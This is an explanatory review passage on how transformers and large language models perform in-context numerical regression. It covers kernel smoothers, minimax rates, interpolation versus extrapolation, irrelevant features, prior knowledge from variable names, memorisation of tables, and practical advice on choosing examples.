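*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can weight the examples by their closeness to the query, fit a polynomial to them by gradient descent, and evaluate that polynomial at the query. If the polynomial is a constant, the method is a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the examples' outputs. With a straight line and h = 5, the method predicts 132.0 at query 18 and 180.0 at query 30, compared with 130.7 and 139.9 for the weighted average.

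The proof shows that the mean squared error above the noise floor falls in proportion to n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs in each, and α is the smoothness of the function. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions. With α = 2, doubling the examples cuts this part of the error by about 43% for one input and 29% for four. A pure copier can't match this rate because the noise in the copied label remains however many examples there are.

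Kim and colleagues had reached nearly the same rate with a network that learns useful features of the inputs during training. Ching and colleagues need far fewer parameters, and the number grows only with the logarithm of n. They also trained a 12-layer transformer on random smooth functions of three inputs. Given 15 to 35 examples, it predicted more accurately than a local cubic fit with tuned settings.

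Neither proof shows that ordinary training finds these solutions, since both assume training has already reached a nearly minimal error. They also provide little information about extrapolation, because the queries come from the same region as the examples. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) adds that a network can specialise in the tasks it was trained on, which can make it less robust on new ones.

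The networks in these studies learned from regression prompts, usually with each input and its label together in one vector. A language model learns from text and reads numbers as tokens. This difference can greatly affect accuracy. On linear functions, Lin's small transformer was far more accurate than Nemotron-120B. Theory about networks trained on regression prompts shows what attention can do, but not which method a language model uses. Ching and colleagues leave the extension to next-token prediction for future work.

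### Copying a difference instead of a number

Two interpretability studies of language models have found circuits that match and retrieve as induction heads do, but can output numbers that are not in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used off-by-one addition, in which each example's answer is one too high, as in 1 + 1 = 3. It identified heads that pass on the operation "add one" where an ordinary induction head would pass on a token.

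In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on series in which no number occurs twice but the differences between neighbours repeat. One series contains 411, 417, 409 and later 444, 450. The steps from 411 to 417 and from 444 to 450 are both +6. The earlier +6 was followed by −8, so the next number after 450 should be 442, which has not appeared before.

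To find out how the model does this, the researchers copied internal activations from a run on such a series into a run on a series made up entirely of 100s. This made the model more likely to predict 100 plus the correct difference. The effect came mainly from the position where the earlier difference had occurred, starting at about layer 14 of 32. Linear readouts could also recover the difference there. This suggests that a circuit retrieves a stored difference and adds it to the latest number.

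But the model was not good at the task overall. Its mean absolute error over 10,000 series was 4.27, while repeating the last number would give an error of about 5, the average step size. The reported R² of 0.9958 is high only because the series lie at very different levels between 0 and 999. Chowdhury and colleagues traced the mechanism on 100 series that the model had continued correctly, so their account describes its successes, which may not be typical.

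A similar circuit could interpolate between number pairs. At query 18, it would retrieve 140 from the nearest example, compute that labels rise by 4 per unit, and subtract 8 to get 132. At query 30, it would add 40 and output 180. Such a model would depend on the nearest example as much as a copier does, but would rarely repeat that example's label. No published study appears to have tested for this circuit in prompts of number pairs, though the same transfer method could be used.

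## Queries unlike the examples, and the part played by prior knowledge

Rules that nearly agree between the examples can be hundreds of units apart beyond them. The table shows what happens in the worked example, where the last input is 20, when the query moves out to 30 and then to 100:

| Rule | Query 30 | Query 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (1-NN) | 140 | 140 |
| 2-NN average | 120 | 120 |
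| Kernel smoother, width 10 | 131.8 | 140 |
| Squared exponential GP, length scale 8 | 122 | 103.3 |
| Least-squares line | 173.3 | 418.3 |
| Last segment, extended | 180 | 460 |
| Parabola through the examples | 190 | 820 |

Far from the examples, the kernel smoother gives almost all the weight to the nearest example, so it effectively copies that example's label. The GP's prediction returns to the mean of the labels, and the two lines and the parabola each continue the trend differently. None of these rules is right for every function. If the true outputs level off after input 20, for example, copying is more accurate than all three trend rules. A model's error on distant queries therefore depends on the function as well as on the model.

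A query can lie outside the range of the example inputs without its answer lying outside the range of the labels, and the reverse can also happen. If the function is shaped like a hill, a query far to the right of all the examples may have an answer close to a label already in the prompt. A query at the peak may lie between two examples and have an answer higher than both of their labels.

Most of the experiments described so far reveal little about either case. Akata and colleagues drew queries and examples from the same range, so a query falls beyond the outermost examples in only 4% of prompts (2 in 50) when there are 49 examples, but in 40% when there are four. Splitting the existing results by the query's position would be an easy way to test extrapolation.

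When inputs have many dimensions, almost every query requires extrapolation, meaning that no weighted average of the example inputs equals it. With ten dimensions and 20 examples drawn from a bell curve, even a query at the exact centre requires extrapolation in half of all prompts, and queries farther out require it more often. This may partly explain why errors grew so steeply with the number of dimensions.

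### Lin's test with answers outside the labels

Lin tested extrapolation directly, using Nemotron-120B and noisy linear functions. Every query had a true answer above the highest label in the prompt or below the lowest. The table gives the share of prompts in which the model's own answer also fell outside the labels, followed by mean absolute errors (MAE):

| Inputs | Examples | Model outside the labels | MAE, model | MAE, least squares | MAE, 1-NN |
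|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.732 | 0.414 | 3.426 |
| 5 | 12 | 80.0% | 1.747 | 0.539 | 3.811 |
| 10 | 20 | 86.7% | 1.093 | 0.634 | 3.319 |

Labels in this task normally have a standard deviation of about 1. Copying the nearest example's label missed by 3.4 on average, so the true answers must have been far outside the usual range, probably about 4 away from zero.

Copying or averaging the labels can't produce an answer outside their range, so Nemotron did something else in at least three quarters of the prompts. Pesut's early plots of GPT-3 continuing a trend also suggest something other than copying or averaging.

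With two inputs, if the model had copied the nearest label in all of the remaining 23% of prompts and missed by the average 3.43, those prompts alone would have added 0.80 to its mean error. Its mean error was only 0.73, so it probably copied in fewer of them. This limit is loose, because the model may have stayed inside the range of the labels mainly when the true answer was just outside it, and copying would then have missed by less. With five or ten inputs, the error is large enough for the model to have copied every time it stayed inside the range.

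Leaving the label range is a weak test, though, because an answer slightly above the highest label counts as much as the correct one, and so does a wild guess. A good control would count how often the model leaves the range when the true answer lies inside it. The size of the errors is more informative. Compared with copying, the model reduced the error by 79% with two inputs, 54% with five and 67% with ten, while least squares reduced it by 81% to 88%.

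The model could produce this result without fitting a line to all the examples. It could take the nearest label and add a step calculated from one other example, much like the circuit that retrieves a stored difference and adds it to the latest number. It could also extrapolate for queries outside the range of the examples but copy the nearest label for queries between them. Because every function in the test is linear, continuing the trend is always correct, but doing so on a curve that flattens would produce large errors.

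The apparent rise from 77% to 87% may be due to chance. The three percentages correspond to 23, 24 and 26 prompts out of 30, and if Lin used only 30 prompts per condition, differences of that size are weak evidence of a real rise.

The result for ten inputs is harder to explain. On ordinary prompts with ten inputs, Nemotron did about as badly as guessing the mean of the labels, yet here it avoided two thirds of the copier's error. Larger inputs may make the pattern easier to detect. The result could also depend on how the queries were constructed, which the thesis doesn't describe. For instance, if each query were an example's inputs multiplied by a constant, the model could multiply that example's label by the same constant without estimating any weights.

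### Irrelevant inputs and the single-direction hypothesis

In Lin's test with irrelevant features, where the output is the sum of the relevant ones, three irrelevant features barely affected Nemotron when one feature was relevant but raised its error sharply when two were. Lin also ran prompts with more features:

| Features shown | RMSE, one relevant | RMSE, two relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant ones only | 0.108 | 0.110 |
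| 5 | 0.121 | 0.702 |
| 10 | 0.156 | 1.009 |
| 20 | 0.271 | 1.124 |

The first column of errors rules out any method based on plain distance, because 19 random features would dominate the distance between inputs. But it's weak evidence of regression, because the model only has to find which feature matches the outputs and copy that feature's value from the query instead of from an example.

Lin's explanation, that the model does regression along a single direction, fails because a sum of two features also has only one direction. Lin's other results also count against it. When three features all had a weight of 1, the model's error was close to the noise. When the three weights were random, no standard method, including ridge regression, accounted for more than 35% of the variation in the model's answers. Both functions have three relevant features and one direction, and the obvious difference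 is that the first is a plain sum.

Lin sees support for the idea in research on task vectors. A task vector is an internal state that researchers take from a prompt with examples and insert into a prompt without any, where it makes the model perform the same task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that it acts like one example blended from all the originals. A single blended example can support only a rank-one mapping, in which every output is a multiple of the same vector.

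That limit matters when the output is a vector. Dong and colleagues confirmed that language models using one task vector fail on mappings that need a rank above one. The output in Lin's test is a single number, and a linear map to a single number has a rank of at most one, however many inputs it takes. One blended example could therefore hold the correct weights for two features or for ten.

A better explanation may be that the model often misses one of the two relevant features. Using only one would give an RMSE of 1.005, almost exactly the 1.009 it scored with ten features. Finding both in about half the prompts and one in the rest would give about 0.71, close to the 0.702 it scored with five. The number of possibilities alone can't explain the difficulty, because five features form only ten pairs, while the test with one relevant feature among 20 has 20 candidates and a much lower error.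 Pairs may be harder because checking one takes an addition for every example, while checking a single feature takes only a comparison.

The model might instead find both features but give each half its proper weight, which would also produce an RMSE of about 0.71. A third possibility is that it relies on familiar patterns. When a prompt shows only relevant features, the output is the sum of all the numbers listed, which is presumably a common pattern in training text, and irrelevant features break that pattern. A tester could separate these explanations by raising one relevant feature of the query by 1 in each prompt and measuring how much the answer changes. It should change by 1 if the model uses that feature fully, by 0.5 if it halves the weight, and not at all if it misses the feature.

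### Prior knowledge as a third source of answers

If the model recognises sums, some of its accuracy comes from training and not from the examples. Prior knowledge matters most when the examples provide little information about the query. Lei and Cooper gave a model two examples with inputs between −5 and 5, then asked for values at inputs from 10 to 10,000. The model gave values close to zero when told the function was a bell curve, and broadly continued the line when told it was linear. The examples alone could not have produced this difference, though the test covered only three functions of each type.

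Nafar and colleagues separated the two sources more systematically. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B to predict used-car prices, medical insurance costs, and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school. The prompts held 10, 30 or 100 examples with one, two or three features, added in order of importance. The researchers compared four versions:

- **Named:** the prompt gives the real names of the features and of the output.
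- **Anonymised:** the names become "Feature 1", "Output" and so on, while the numbers stay the same.
- **Randomised:** the names are real, but random numbers replace the labels.
- **No examples:** the prompt gives the names and the mean and spread of the output.

Real feature names consistently lowered the squared error compared with anonymous ones. The gap was large with 10 examples but almost disappeared with 100. With 10 examples and all three features named, the language models generally beat both ridge regression and a random forest. Unrelated names, such as "Married" in place of "Smoker Status", did no better than anonymous ones, so the benefit came from the meaning of the real names.

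Randomised labels gave the worst results, and adding more examples with such labels made the results worse. A model that answered from prior knowledge alone would have ignored those labels. On the admissions data, feature names made almost no difference, and without examples most predictions were no better than predicting the mean. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained little about Indian admissions.

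Adding features helped even in the anonymised prompts, and it helped the language models more than it helped ridge regression or the random forest. The gains didn't follow the features' importance, so the researchers suspected that the models recognised the numbers themselves. They note that the effect was absent from the admissions data. But the evidence for recognition is weak, because the three admissions features are highly correlated and the second and third could add little for any method.

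With real data, variable names and examples usually support the same answer. Ma and colleagues designed tasks that separate their effects. One task concerns how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. Width and depth were equal in every example but differed in the queries, so the models couldn't tell from the examples which mattered more. With neutral descriptions, the models showed no preference for either variable. When the variables were named, the models' answers reflected the physical roles of width and depth, and when the researchers swapped the names, the preference usually reversed.

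They then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names, and scored the answers from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the contradicting examples). With all five replaced, the median score was −0.86 without names but only −0.24 with them. They used such comparisons to calculate a prior weight, which is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the examples have no effect. This weight ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. On a task about soil strength, the models followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. In prompts with 20 examples, the weight fell towards 0 as the number of contradicting examples rose.

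In *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2024) report less favourable results on learning from numbers alone. They gave GPT-4 a set of 25 points from each of ten functions of one variable. It modelled straight lines and parabolas accurately but struggled with periodic functions, and overall it did much worse than a small neural network trained on the same points.

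They also had GPT-4 predict whether a person's income was high or low, using 100 examples from a US census table. It was right 62.6% of the time when given only numbers, and 79.4% when also given descriptions of the features and told to use domain knowledge. A small network scored 73.9% when trained on 100 examples and 82.0% with 10,000. About three quarters of the people in the original table have low incomes, so unless the test set was balanced, always answering "low" would have beaten the 62.6%.

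Their third task was extrapolation in time. GPT-4 was given carbon dioxide levels up to 1980 and had to predict those for 1990 to 1992. With bare numbers, it underestimated the level and got the seasonal cycle wrong. When the prompt explained what the numbers were, its predictions were about as good as those of a GP with an expert-designed kernel. But GPT-4 may have recalled the real values, which are widely published. Siddiqui and colleagues hid the observatory's name, added a little noise and shifted the data by one unit, but that shift is small compared with the rise of roughly 15 parts per million over the decade.

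### When memory looks like interpolation

A memorised value can pass every simple test for interpolation. Suppose the table behind the worked example was in a model's training data, and the model memorised the output at 18, which is 131. Its answer lies between the neighbouring labels, repeats neither and has no error.

Adding 50 to every label in the prompt would help show whether a model interpolates or relies on memory. Linear interpolation between neighbours would then give 182 instead of 132, while a model relying on memory would still output 131. Changing the labels is a stronger control than changing the names, because with only the names changed, the numbers may still match data the model memorised.

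Examples in the prompt can even help a model recall training data. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 the first part of an item from a text dataset and asked for the rest. In most cases, it reproduced more items when the prompt also included 25 others from the same dataset. Most of the improvement came from the texts, and adding their labels made little difference. If the same is true of tables of numbers, better performance with more examples could be partly due to better recall.

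A model may have seen a table even if it can't recite it. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran earlier memory tests on six models with the same census table, and none of the models reproduced a single row in 250 attempts. The researchers then used multiple-choice questions, in which a model had to fill in hidden values or pick the real row out of five, and found signs of prior exposure for four of eight public tables.

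Their threshold is low, however, because a model counts as exposed if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real table. General knowledge could be enough for that, since a person's education helps predict their occupation. Their altered versions of each table help separate exposure from general knowledge. One version replaces names and categories with codes, and another shuffles each column separately, which keeps the values but breaks up the real rows.

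Overlap between training and test data can also affect whole benchmarks. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on tables. On 64 two-class tasks, its median accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points above always choosing the most common class. The median gain was much larger, 32.6 points, when the model predicted which quarter of the distribution a number falls in. But many of its best results were on stock prices, where other prices from the same day may nearly determine the answer. The training data also contained test examples from some of the top-scoring tables.

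For real data, the strongest control is a table published after the model's training ended. Ma and colleagues included six such tables, on which language models did about as well as standard methods given the same 100 examples. Bordt (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, also found that models performed reasonably well on new tables, although they had memorised many older ones word for word. Bordt attributes much of that performance to general knowledge, because the models learned from bare examples less efficiently than classical methods did, especially with many inputs. A new table therefore controls for memory but not for prior knowledge, and controlling for both requires hiding the names as well.

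Testing a model on an invented formula may not rule out help from prior knowledge if a familiar formula comes close to it. Nafar and colleagues raise this objection to the wavy function that Vacareanu and colleagues used, which roughly follows a straight line. But that line misses the function by about 5 on average, roughly six times the error that Requeima and colleagues got from Llama-2-7B, so knowing the line can't explain the model's accuracy.

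### Placing examples and anticipating failure

People who rely on a model's numerical answers can avoid many errors by choosing the examples well. If the examples extend slightly past the most extreme queries, the model rarely has to extrapolate. Spacing the examples evenly, rather than at random, roughly halves the average distance from a query to the nearest one, so even a model that copies makes smaller errors on a smooth function.

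When a task has several inputs, the examples should vary each one separately. If width and depth always rise together, it is impossible to tell from the numbers which one matters. Inputs known to be irrelevant are best left out, because adding a few greatly increased Nemotron's error. Random order is safer than sorting by label. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples, accuracy fell, and predictions drifted upwards after an ascending list and downwards after a descending one.

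Accurate names help when examples are few and the system behaves as textbooks describe. They are risky when the data may depart from the usual pattern, as with a faulty instrument or a new material, because a model with a strong prior may discount the examples that show the departure. Running the prompt with and without names shows how much the answer depends on them.

Large errors are most likely on distant queries where the function bends or levels off, on periodic functions, and on functions of many inputs with unfamiliar weights. A simple check is to remove the outermost examples from the prompt and ask the model to predict them. The user can run least squares and the 1-NN rule on the same queries for comparison. If the relationship is roughly linear, least squares may be enough, since it had a lower error than Nemotron in every condition of Lin's two tests.

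These results can't be assumed to hold for free text. In number tasks, queries have a measurable distance from the examples and labels have an order, so "between" and "beyond" have exact meanings. If someone shows a model five letters to customers and asks for a sixth on a new subject, they can't use Lin's 77% to predict how often the model will go beyond the samples.

A model's description of a pattern may not match the values it predicts. Lei and Cooper prompted the model to predict values and label the trend in words in the same response. In one case, the predicted values rose in a nearly straight line, but the model labelled the trend unclear. In another, the visible pattern was rising, but the model labelled it "linear_decreasing".
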